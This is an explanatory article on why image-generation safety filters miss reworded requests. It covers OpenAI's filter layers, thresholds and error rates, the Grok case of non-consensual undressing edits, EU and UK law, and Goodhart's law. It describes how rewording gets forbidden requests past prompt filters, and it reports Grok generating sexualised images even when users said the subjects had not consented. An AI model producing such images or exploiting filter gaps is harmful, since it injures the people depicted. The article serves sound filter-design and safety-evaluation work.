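# Why image-generation safety filters miss reworded requests

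## How requests to an image generator are filtered

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written request, often together with an uploaded photograph. Companies that offer one to the public ban certain pictures, such as sexual images of real people and extremist propaganda, and use filters to enforce the ban. A prompt filter checks the text of a request before the generator runs. An image filter checks both uploaded and generated pictures.

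Filters do well on obvious violations, such as explicit requests. They often do worse on reworded requests, which ask for the same forbidden picture in ordinary language without the typical signs of a violation. This difference results from what each filter measures and when. Even small error rates matter because the volume is so large. OpenAI counts about 4 billion new pictures a week across its products, according to the technology site CIOL in *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026).

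### From request to picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published on 8 September 2026, describes one such system in some detail. A system card is a developer's own account of a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI released a successor, Images 2.6, on 4 November and lists a separate card for it on its *Deployment safety* page, so parts of the system may have changed.

When a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour and asks for a realistic picture of him under arrest, a large language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. The request reaches the image generator only if it passes. OpenAI calls this stage upstream refusal. In April, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) described safety classifiers at this stage. The September wording ("LLM-based policy checks", with "special-purpose safety prompts") suggests that a language model given written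 instructions has replaced them, though OpenAI does not explicitly say that it retired the classifiers.

A request that passes the first check goes to the image system, where a second check covers all the text and pictures that the generator would receive. For this check, OpenAI uses a safety reasoning model, which is a language or vision-language model that reads a written policy and judges a request or picture against it. The system also analyses the photograph and the instruction together. In the neighbour's case, the photograph alone is innocent and arrests are common in crime fiction, but combining the photograph with the instruction would produce a fabricated scene with a real person in it. OpenAI mentions image classifiers for uploads in one paragraph and the reasoning model in the next, so an outside auditor can't be sure whether an upload goes through one check or two.

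The generator runs next, and its training can also prevent a harmful picture. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which reasons about a prompt before drawing, to turn a violating request into a safe picture. An auditor who gets a harmless picture therefore cannot tell whether any filter would have caught a harmful one. Finally, the safety reasoning model checks the finished picture, and the user sees it only if it passes.

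Some controls operate outside this sequence. OpenAI reviews conversations after the fact for signs of biological misuse, partly with human reviewers, and suspends some accounts. To detect child sexual abuse material, OpenAI compared every upload with known images, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). A confirmed match led to a ban and a report to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. Developers who use the generator through OpenAI's API can set moderation to "auto" or "low". OpenAI's reference page, *Create image*, describes "low" only as less restrictive filtering.

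### How each kind of filter reaches a decision

The simplest method is a word list. The program blocks any request that contains a listed term. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) still names blocklists among the company's guardrails, alongside reasoning models. A list is fast and easy to inspect, but it misses words that nobody thought to add, and it blocks harmless sentences that contain a listed word. Hash-matching applies the same idea to pictures. Software computes a short fingerprint of an uploaded picture and compares it with those of known illegal images. This method misses illegal images that nobody has catalogued, and for those OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to classifiers.

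A trained classifier gives each request a score. Its makers collect thousands of examples, label each one safe or unsafe under a policy, and adjust the model until its scores agree with the labels. The policy itself is never an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The score is therefore a proxy for harm, and proxies tend to fail once people select or optimise on them (Goodhart's law).

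OpenAI's public moderation service works this way. For each category, such as violence, it returns a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the model's confidence, along with a yes-or-no flag. In the documentation, OpenAI gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. That is correct as a description, but it does not settle whether a film site ought to block the frame, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. Two details can trip up a builder:

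- Some categories, hate among them, cover text only. A picture without text gets a score of 0 there, which looks like a clean result but means that no check took place.
- OpenAI keeps upgrading the model behind the service, so rules that a developer built on particular scores may need recalibration.

An embedding check measures similarity to stored concepts. The best-known example came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. Boykis (2022) went through its steps after asking why it would censor dolphins. Once the generator has finished a picture, CLIP, a model that places texts and pictures in one shared space of vectors, converts the picture into a vector *e*. The checker then compares *e* with 17 stored vectors, each of which represents a sensitive concept *c*, by cosine similarity:

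cos(*e*, *c*) = (*e* · *c*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*c*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the picture's similarity to any of the concepts exceeds the cut-off for that concept, the checker withholds the picture. According to Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, an addition to the model's documentation, developers set a value for each concept by hand and hid the concepts to make reverse-engineering harder. The error with the dolphins does not seem to have been isolated. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) declined to use the checker for research because it flagged too many acceptable pictures, but still called it suitable for warning users.

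A safety reasoning model takes a written policy and the item to judge as inputs, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Staff can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI built its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgments on policy questions. In image generation, it evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. OpenAI often launches a product with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the product. By October 2025, safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

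A model given a policy in its input can still reach the wrong verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels on every one. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and the better of two openly released models scored 46.3%. The measure is strict and the test used text, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models would judge images. A more useful finding for someone building a filter, also from OpenAI, is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy.

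To limit costs, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm to select the content that Safety Reasoner will review. If they don't select something, it doesn't get that review, so the combined system can miss a case that the reasoning model would have caught.

Developers can also change the generator itself. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data, which leaves the model fewer examples to learn from. Developers can also remove a concept after training by adjusting the model's weights until a prompt for that concept produces something harmless. Neither measure is a filter, because neither judges individual requests or pictures. A change to the weights affects every request and stays in place when people download the model and run it with the filters switched off. It also doesn't mark requests as allowed or blocked,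 so an auditor has no log of blocks to examine and no setting to adjust.

### Threshold, miss rate and false block rate

A filter that gives a score needs a threshold, the score at or above which it blocks. The choice of threshold trades one kind of error for another. The miss rate is the share of violating requests or pictures that a filter lets through. The false block rate is the share of permitted requests or pictures that it blocks. Take an invented test with 10,000 requests, of which 100 break the rules, and one filter at two thresholds:

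| Threshold | Violating, blocked | Violating, let through | Permitted, blocked | Permitted, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the miss rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%, and the false block rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. At 0.5, the miss rate falls to 10% and the false block rate rises to 5%. Permitted requests outnumber violating ones so heavily that they make up most of the blocked requests at both thresholds, with 99 of 169 at 0.8 and 495 of 585 at 0.5. On a service that handles 4 billion pictures a week, nearly all of them permitted, a false block rate of 1% would mean about 40 million wrongful refusals a week.

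Whether a missed case or a false alarm is worse depends on the harm. OpenAI tuned its 2025 classifier, which detects children in uploaded photographs, to label borderline cases as "child", accepting that it would sometimes mislabel young-looking adults.

When a generator uses several filter layers, a forbidden picture reaches the user only if every layer misses it, but a permitted request fails if any layer blocks it. Adding a layer can therefore lower the miss rate but not raise it, and can raise the false block rate but not lower it. The miss rate falls less when the layers tend to miss the same requests. Two layers that each miss 20% would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but 20% if they always missed the same requests. In a test of OpenAI's Images 2.0, the prompt layer missed 156 of 685 violating pictures and the image layer missed 87. Both layers missed 27 of the pictures,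 compared with about 20 expected if their errors were independent.

An extra layer of filtering can block more permitted requests. OpenAI reported in 2025 that, on prompts from testers trying to break the rules, adding chat model refusals to the other filters raised the safety score from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for allowing permitted requests from 0.941 to 0.856. On prompts closer to everyday use, the second score barely changed.

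### Words, intent and picture

No filter directly observes all three of a request's words, the user's intent and the resulting picture. A prompt filter reads the words and must predict the picture, while an image filter examines the picture, which may reveal little about why the user wanted it. For example, a history teacher and a propagandist can request the same hateful symbol, and in 2025 OpenAI allowed such symbols in critical or educational contexts. The same sentence can also produce a different picture on each run, because generation involves chance, and many different sentences can describe the same picture.

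In April OpenAI wrote that it had trained its safety reasoning model to reason about "content policies"; by September it had changed this to "prompt intent and content policies". Both system cards also say that evaluation moved from matching cases against a taxonomy to assessing how likely a harmful picture is. That seems the right direction, but the new wording is not evidence of how well the model infers intent.

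In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Discrepancy Between Moderation API and DALL-E 3 Content Violation*, a developer reported that DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI retired in May 2026, rejected requests that OpenAI's text moderation service had marked as safe. Most of them were accepted, the developer said, after a slight change to the text that kept the meaning. This is one person's account, and the requests may have been harmless, in which case the mistake was rejecting them at first. Either way, the filter apparently treated two wordings of what the developer regarded as one request differently. This raises the question of whether a filter that reliably blocks an obvious request for a forbidden picture also blocks a reworded request for the same picture.

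## Deciding what the filter must prevent

Before testers can count a filter's misses, someone has to decide which requests break the rules. If the rules leave out a harm, the filter can score well on every test while the harm continues. The rules also determine whether two differently worded requests count as requests for the same forbidden picture.

### Content, intent and outcome

A content rule forbids things that a picture shows, such as nudity or an extremist flag. An intent rule forbids a purpose, such as humiliating a colleague. An outcome rule forbids an effect on someone, such as a sexualised picture of a real woman who never agreed to it. Each needs different evidence:

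| Target | Evidence the system usually has | Evidence it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | The request, any uploaded picture, the finished picture | Whether the person is real, whether she agreed |
| Harmful intent | Any purpose the user states, earlier messages, the account's history | The real purpose, if the user hides it or gives none |
| Harmful outcome | What the picture will probably show, sometimes where it will appear | Consent, identity, what people later do with the picture |

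Content is the easiest to check, because two reviewers looking at the same picture will usually agree on whether it shows a naked person. They can't tell from the picture whether that person consented. A photograph of a woman on a beach is the same file whether she or a former partner uploaded it.

A rule about outcomes comes closest to the actual harm, but much of the outcome happens after the generator has finished. An edited picture can stay on one laptop or reach the employer of the woman it shows. Whoever writes the rule has to pick facts that the system can check and decide in advance what the filter does when one of them is missing. That default can matter as much as the rule. OpenAI took a step from judging content towards judging outcomes when it moved away from a taxonomy of cases.

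### The Grok case

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which has the same owner as the social network X. X users could tag Grok under anyone's post and ask it to edit the photograph, and Grok published the result on X. From late December 2025, users sent it large numbers of requests to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did a broader analysis and estimated 65%, or just over three million.

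AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had published a smaller count in early January. For that count, Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. About 8,500 users had requested the images. Gemini, Google's vision-language model, labelled each image for the presence of a person, apparent age and gender, clothing and public figures:

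- 94% of the images showed a person.
- Of the images with a person, 55% showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. Of those, 81% showed people who presented as women.
- 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud went through this group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.
- 6% showed public figures, so most of the others were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

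Bouchaud's summary gives 53% as the share of all images showing minimal attire, although 55% of 94% is nearer 52%. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the fractions for clothing and gender, but with so few images, a figure of 55% is accurate only to within about ten percentage points. Bouchaud doesn't claim that the sample represents everything Grok produced.

The labels describe clothing, which is a bigger limitation for someone writing a rule. Bouchaud did not measure nudity or consent, so the 55% is not a rate of violations. One clue about consent is that 97.5% of the replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the original poster. But this figure covers every kind of mention, and perhaps only a quarter of the mentions asked for an image.

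AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from later in January, describes the users' requests as simple and straightforward, with no need to circumvent the system. Bouchaud also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda, which users had requested explicitly enough to suggest that prompt filtering was inadequate. A content rule could have blocked much of that propaganda, since the requests named the forbidden symbols, but it would have blocked far fewer of the pictures of women.

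### Why a rule against nudity misses the harm

Underwear and swimwear cover the parts of the body that a nudity rule normally names, so such a rule would permit most of the pictures in Bouchaud's largest category. A tester applying the rule would record a false block if the filter stopped one of these permitted pictures, and no miss if it let one through. The filter could have had excellent test results in the same week that it let through hundreds of thousands of them.

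A longer list of forbidden body parts would not fix this. AI Forensics gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. The edit may reveal only her hair, but it still exposes her in a way she did not choose. A nudity rule also blocks harmless pictures, such as life drawings and medical illustrations.

An image filter can't always separate permitted pictures from violating ones, because the two can look the same. In an invented set of 1,000 edits that show real people in swimwear, 900 of the people did not consent and 100 did. If the two groups look alike, the filter gives them similar scores. Blocking every edit stops 100 permitted pictures, and allowing every edit misses 900 violations. Any threshold in between blocks a similar share of each group. Training on more pictures would not help, because the pictures don't show who consented.

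Besides the pictures, X had records of which account had posted the photograph and which had asked for the edit, and it would publish the result itself. This evidence does not prove a lack of consent, since friends edit each other's photographs and people post photographs of others. It would still have supported a stricter rule for edits that a stranger requests.

### X's changes and Ofcom's investigation

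An early statement from X's safety team focused on child sexual abuse material, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, although many countries also ban synthetic intimate images of adults who have not consented. On 9 January X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of generations before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. On 15 January X announced measures to stop Grok's account from creating intimate images of people.

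By 13–14 January, the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10%. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards, which seems likely. But a few days earlier X had also changed who could make requests, so the fall does not measure how well a new filter worked. The changes also did not carry over to xAI's Grok website and app, where people could still make far more explicit pictures than on X.

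In April, X's safety team said that the company bans "nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and the use of its tools "to undress real people", as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The second phrase describes the harm more closely than a nudity rule does, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether replacing a dress with a bikini counts as undressing. The same article reports that Grok's website kept hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and that the companies removed them after journalists asked about them.

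Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. According to the case page, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had found that accounts without an age check could sometimes reach pornography behind X's age gate. After X corrected this, Ofcom stopped investigating its duties towards children without making findings on them. In early December the investigation was still open, and Ofcom had not found that X broke the law. If Ofcom sees reasonable grounds to believe X did, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

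The outcome may be of limited use to filter builders, because the investigation is mainly about pictures that already exist. Ofcom has been examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users can report it and how X's moderators handled the reports. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Act generally covers a chatbot's pictures only if they are pornographic, come from an internet search or can reach other users. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, is separately investigating, among other things, whether Grok had appropriate safeguards against harmful pictures made with personal data.

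### What the law requires

British law prohibits sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one. Since 6 February 2026, it has also prohibited creating such an image or asking someone to create one.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Both apply to AI systems. One concerns child sexual abuse material. The other, point (ba), concerns "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", and similar depictions of a person in sexually explicit activities, where the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

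Paragraph 1a limits when a provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the market to two cases. The first is a system for which making this material "is the intended purpose", such as an app sold for undressing people in photographs. The second covers general image generators. Their provider breaks the ban if it could have foreseen that people would be able to get the material from the system repeatedly, without major technical changes to it, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. These safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct observed or reported misuse. Deployers, who take responsibility for using a system, break the ban if they use it for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

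For the maker of a general image generator, then, whether the ban applies depends on the adequacy of its safeguards. The law firm William Fry reads the ban the same way in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), noting that a system's capability alone does not trigger it. The firm also doubts that a provider could show adequacy with contractual terms alone.

Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, lists prompt guardrails, content filters and refusal training as examples of safeguards. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification. Rewording a request needs no technical modification, so a provider that tested its filter only on obvious cases would seem to be in a weak position,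 although no court has yet had time to decide the point.

A company could comply with point (ba), the ban on intimate material, and still allow much of what happened on X in the Grok case. The recital excludes realistic, partially nude depictions that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, so many of the underwear and bikini pictures that Bouchaud counted would probably fall outside the ban. Pictures of children raise separate questions under the other prohibition.

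The prohibitions started to apply on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce them, with fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so its interpretation of the prohibitions may still change.

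### Can a filter judge intent?

A common objection to intent rules is that a prompt doesn't reveal intent. A history teacher and a propagandist who request the same symbol look alike to a filter, and the propagandist has no reason to state his purpose. A model built to detect bad intent will tend to learn how people with bad intent typically write. Those writing patterns are another proxy for intent, and a reworded request can leave them out too.

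I think this objection is right about hidden intent, but it does not excuse what happened with Grok.

In tests by Reuters, Grok kept generating sexualised images of people even when users said in the prompt that the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

A filter can use a user's stated intent to become stricter, but should not use it to become more lenient. For example, a user who writes that the woman in a photograph would object has given good evidence against the request, but a claim that she agreed is very weak evidence of consent because anyone can type it.

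An outcome rule avoids most of the difficulty, because the filter has to establish what the picture would show and of whom, but not the user's motive. EU law already treats deepfakes this way for labelling. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that the assessment under the Commission's guidelines is objective and does not require an intent to deceive.

The rule blocks some legitimate uses. A shopper may want to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it, and a surgeon may want to show a patient the likely result of an operation. Recital 12 lists try-on and medical applications among the uses that the EU ban does not prohibit if they expose no intimate parts or the person has given explicit consent. A service that records consent can allow such uses, but it must also verify that the person who consented is the person in the photograph. The operator of a general image generator may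 reasonably leave these uses to specialist services. How many permitted requests the filter may block is a separate decision, which the operator makes when choosing the threshold.

### A rule rewritten

A typical list of contents might read:

> Block nudity, exposed genitals, sexual acts and pornography.

A version that describes the harm is longer:

> Do not make or edit a realistic picture so that an identifiable person appears sexualised, or more undressed than in the uploaded photograph, unless the service has a record of that person's consent. A user's claim of consent is not a record. Assume that a photograph of a person shows a real person. Removing religious dress counts as undressing. Never sexualise anyone who may be under 18, whatever the record contains.

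The two rules give different answers in several ordinary cases:

| Request | List of contents | Description of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Put a stranger in underwear | Allow | Block |
| Remove a woman's hijab | Allow | Block |
| Show a shopper in a swimsuit, with her consent on record | Allow | Allow |
| Show a shopper in a swimsuit, with no record | Allow | Block, perhaps wrongly |
| Paint an imaginary adult nude in a Renaissance style | Block | Allow |

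The longer rule goes further than the EU ban, and a service might keep a separate nudity rule for other reasons, such as having children among its users. To apply the longer rule, the filter needs the upload, the instruction and the result together, along with any consent record, because it cannot determine from the finished picture alone whether the person was wearing more in the original. People can still disagree about what counts as "sexualised", so those who label training examples will need sample pictures that do and do not qualify, or each of them will apply the word differently.

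## Why a filter tuned on obvious cases misses reworded requests

Even if its rule describes the harm well, a prompt filter can check only the text of a request, and the harm is in the picture.

### Score and harm

Let *x* be the text of a request. The filter computes a score *s*(*x*) and blocks the request if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the generator, given *x*, produces a picture that breaks the rules. The filter's decision depends only on *s*(*x*), because it has no access to *h*(*x*).

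If a prompt filter is the only safeguard, a user's chance of getting a forbidden picture is 0 when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t* and *h*(*x*) when *s*(*x*) < *t*. Rewording replaces *x* with another text *x′*. It gets the forbidden picture past the filter when

*s*(*x′*) < *t* ≤ *s*(*x*), while *h*(*x′*) ≈ *h*(*x*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter's threshold is 0.5. An obvious request with a harm of 0.90 scores 0.97, so the filter blocks it. One rewording scores 0.20 and passes, but its harm is 0.85, so the user gets the forbidden picture 85% of the time. Another scores 0.10 and also passes, but its harm is only 0.05 because the generator usually draws something else. Only the first rewording is a serious miss, so a tester who counts passing texts without checking the pictures will overstate how badly the filter does.

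A filter has a low miss rate on every kind of request only if *s* tracks *h* however the request is worded. Tuning on obvious cases gives it little chance to learn this.

### Words that accompany the harm

Training rewards a classifier for using anything that separates the violating examples from the permitted ones, whether or not it has much to do with the harm. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study in which researchers looked for the items in patients' records that best predicted a future stroke. These included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, which depends partly on who goes to the doctor, so the model had largely picked out people who use a lot of health care.

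A prompt classifier can go wrong in the same way with words. In an invented example, developers train one on equal numbers of violating and permitted requests. Five typical signs of a violation, such as explicit terms, each occur in 40% of the violating examples and 1% of the permitted ones, independently of each other. Each sign present multiplies the odds of a violation by 40 (40%/1%), and each sign absent multiplies them by about 0.61 (60%/99%).

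| Signs in the request | Odds of a violation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 to 1 | 0.08 |
| One | 5.4 to 1 | 0.84 |
| Two | 356 to 1 | over 0.99 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks every request that contains at least one sign. On new examples from the same source, it catches 92% of violations, since only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of them contain no sign, and it blocks 5% of permitted requests. But a reworded request with none of the signs scores 0.08 whatever picture it describes, so the filter misses every violation reworded this way. The absence of signs lowers the score because most of the violations in the training data had at least one.

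Modern classifiers are less crude than this because they take account of word order and context. But if a handful of words is enough to sort nearly all the training examples correctly, learning what the requested pictures would show can still do little to improve a classifier's accuracy in training.

### The precedent in hate-speech detection

Hate speech researchers met this problem years before image generators became popular. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues used comments from Wikipedia's talk pages to show how imbalanced training data can bias a classifier. According to the researchers' explanation, as summarised in *SS-BERT* (2021), words for groups of people, such as those for a religion or a sexual orientation, appear much more often in toxic comments than in others. A classifier trained on such comments therefore learns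 to treat the words themselves as toxic and flags harmless sentences that contain them.

One response was to add harmless comments containing the same words to the training data. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared two versions of a toxicity model from Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The later version, which used bias-reduction techniques, was less biased but still showed some bias. Its errors were mostly false blocks, and errors that would lead to misses were rare.

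One of the two test sets behind that last finding consisted of 77,000 simple sentences built from templates, each meant to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless. Such a test can't reveal much about violations in unusual wording, so the finding counts less against using these studies to explain misses than it seems to.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test for hate-speech detectors. They interviewed 21 staff members of organisations that work on online hate, reviewed earlier research and wrote 29 sets of short test sentences. Eighteen sets express hate in different ways. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as a sentence that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the final test contained 3,728 sentences.

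Röttger and colleagues then tested four classifiers. Two were versions of the language model BERT that they had trained on different collections of tweets. The others were Perspective and SiftNinja, a commercial product. In the table, explicit hate combines three sets of openly hateful statements, and implicit hate is one set of statements that demean a group without stating the hatred outright. Negated hate is a set of harmless sentences that deny a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die.

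| Classifier | Miss rate, explicit hate | Miss rate, implicit hate | False block rate, negated hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first collection | 10% | 29% | 87% |
| BERT, second collection | 15% | 39% | 88% |
| Perspective | 2% | 15% | 96% |
| SiftNinja | 94% | 100% | 4% |

SiftNinja had a low false block rate because it flagged few sentences of any kind. The other three models missed two to six times as many implicit statements as explicit ones. They also blocked nearly all the negated sentences, which use the words of hate speech to say the opposite. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models had, to some extent, learned simple keyword rules.

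The qualification "to some extent" is necessary. Perspective correctly flagged 99% of hateful statements phrased as questions, so it could handle a change of sentence form. It also handled swearing well, flagging hateful uses and allowing harmless ones. But it missed 34% of the hateful sentences that contained slurs, which a simple keyword rule would have caught. These results date from December 2020 and January 2021, and the safety reasoning models of 2026 may well handle negation much better. Image requests also differ from hate speech in that the harm comes from the image a generator produces, not from the text the classifier examines.

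### Ordinary phrasings missing from the training data

A classifier might learn to ignore misleading words if its training data contained enough violations without them. Such examples are hard to find. A developer who searches old requests for explicit terms will miss violations that don't use those terms. Collecting the requests that an earlier filter blocked will yield only what that filter could recognise, so the new filter may have the same gaps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make the general point in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that data which are easier to collect are more likely to end up in a training set.

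HateCheck gives some direct evidence that the choice of data matters. The two BERT models had the same architecture but were trained on different collections of tweets. On sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned, the model trained on the second collection was right 74% of the time for Muslims and 37% of the time for disabled people. The model trained on the first collection was right 72% and 71% of the time for those two groups, but only 35% of the time for women. Changing only the group mentioned could halve a model's accuracy, and which group had that effect depended on the training data.

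Gaps can be wider between languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the test to ten languages but left out the sentences about reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. A filter that has learned the typical signs of a violation in English may not find the same signs in other languages.

Developers may not notice the gap, because they often take their test examples from the same source as their training data. In another invented example, a filter catches 98% of obvious violations and 55% of reworded ones. If *r* is the share of violating requests that are reworded, the filter catches

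0.98 × (1 − *r*) + 0.55 × *r* = 0.98 − 0.43*r*.

| Violating requests | Share reworded | Caught | Missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 5% | 95.9% | 415 |
| Traffic after release | 60% | 72.2% | 2,780 |

The filter is the same in both rows. Misses are almost seven times as common after release because the mix of requests has changed. The 95.9% is correct for the test set, but a developer can learn almost nothing from it about the 55% catch rate on reworded requests, because they make up only one in twenty of the violations tested. If the filter had caught none of them, the result would still have been 93.1%. Reporting the two kinds of request separately would have exposed the problem.

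### When the filter and the generator interpret a text differently

Better data would not remove every miss, because the filter and the generator are usually different models with different training. The filter learns from labelled requests, while the generator learns from pictures paired with text, which teaches it which objects, settings and people tend to appear together.

A filter's text model and an image generator can interpret the same request differently. For example, if someone requests a bat on a kitchen table, the text model might take "bat" to mean sports equipment while the generator draws the animal. Both readings fit the words. If the service banned pictures of animals, the filter would miss the violation, yet someone reviewing the text could not point to a mistake.

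The generator also has to fill in what the text leaves out. If a request mentions only a place, an occasion and two people, the generator supplies the clothes, postures and facial expressions from what it has learned. A forbidden detail can therefore appear in the picture with no word for it in the request. This means *h* depends on associations inside the generator that *s* may not reflect at all.

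The gap may widen if the first check is a small model, because the generator may handle more languages or longer descriptions than the filter does. Upgrading the generator can also create misses. If the new generator correctly renders a kind of description that the old one garbled, *h* rises for every request of that kind while the filter's scores stay the same. The texts were harmless when the developers labelled them, so the labels are now out of date.

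Some designs reduce the mismatch. OpenAI's second check covers everything its generator would receive, so both models at least work from the same input. An image filter avoids the problem by judging the finished picture, though changes to the harmless parts of the picture can make it miss the harmful part.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975, describes how selection affects gaps like these. Thomas and Uminsky trace the law to central banks' attempts to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases, the relationship broke down once the banks targeted the measure.

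*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but can only measure a proxy *M*, and permits anything with *M* at or above a cut-off *c*. A prompt filter fits this model closely. The operator is the regulator, *G* is the harmlessness of the picture, and *M* is the harmlessness the filter estimates from the text, so a high *M* corresponds to a low score *s*.

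Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for high proxy values also selects for errors that raised them. The requests that a filter rates as safest will therefore be, on average, somewhat less safe than rated. The same thing happens when a developer tests twenty candidate filters and releases the one with the best result, because part of that result was luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form of Goodhart's law unavoidable with any inexact measure.

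*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) may show errors building up under selection. Among the outputs of an ordinary language model that Perspective flagged as toxic, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all outputs. For a model trained on text already filtered for toxicity, the share among flagged outputs was 30.2%. One of the researchers read 50 randomly chosen continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. With much of the plainly toxic text gone, Perspective's mistakes seem to have made up more of what it still flagged, although one person's reading of 50 continuations can't establish that.

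Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, a filter that relies on typical signs can be accurate on obvious requests but useless on reworded ones. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the relationship itself differs between regions, and the bat on the kitchen table is arguably one of these. But the name "extremal" suits filters poorly, because a reworded request need not be extreme in anything the filter measures. It gets the same low score as millions of permitted requests.

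In causal Goodhart, the regulator changes the proxy without changing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that learns to rate answers by their length, because informative answers tend to be longer. Optimising against that model yields longer answers that are no better. An operator could make the same error by automatically deleting flagged words from a request and running the rest. The filter's score would fall, but the remaining text might still describe the forbidden picture, because the deleted words had appeared alongside the harm in the training data without causing it.

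Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's, such as a user who wants a forbidden picture and chooses among phrasings, knowing or guessing that the filter will judge by the words. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if managers at the company reward a team for its filter's catch rate, the team can raise that rate from 72.2% to 95.9% in the example above by filling the test set with obvious cases, without changing the filter.

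These forms overlap in practice. A user who rewords a request is an adversary, and succeeds by finding wording for which the relationship the filter learned does not hold.

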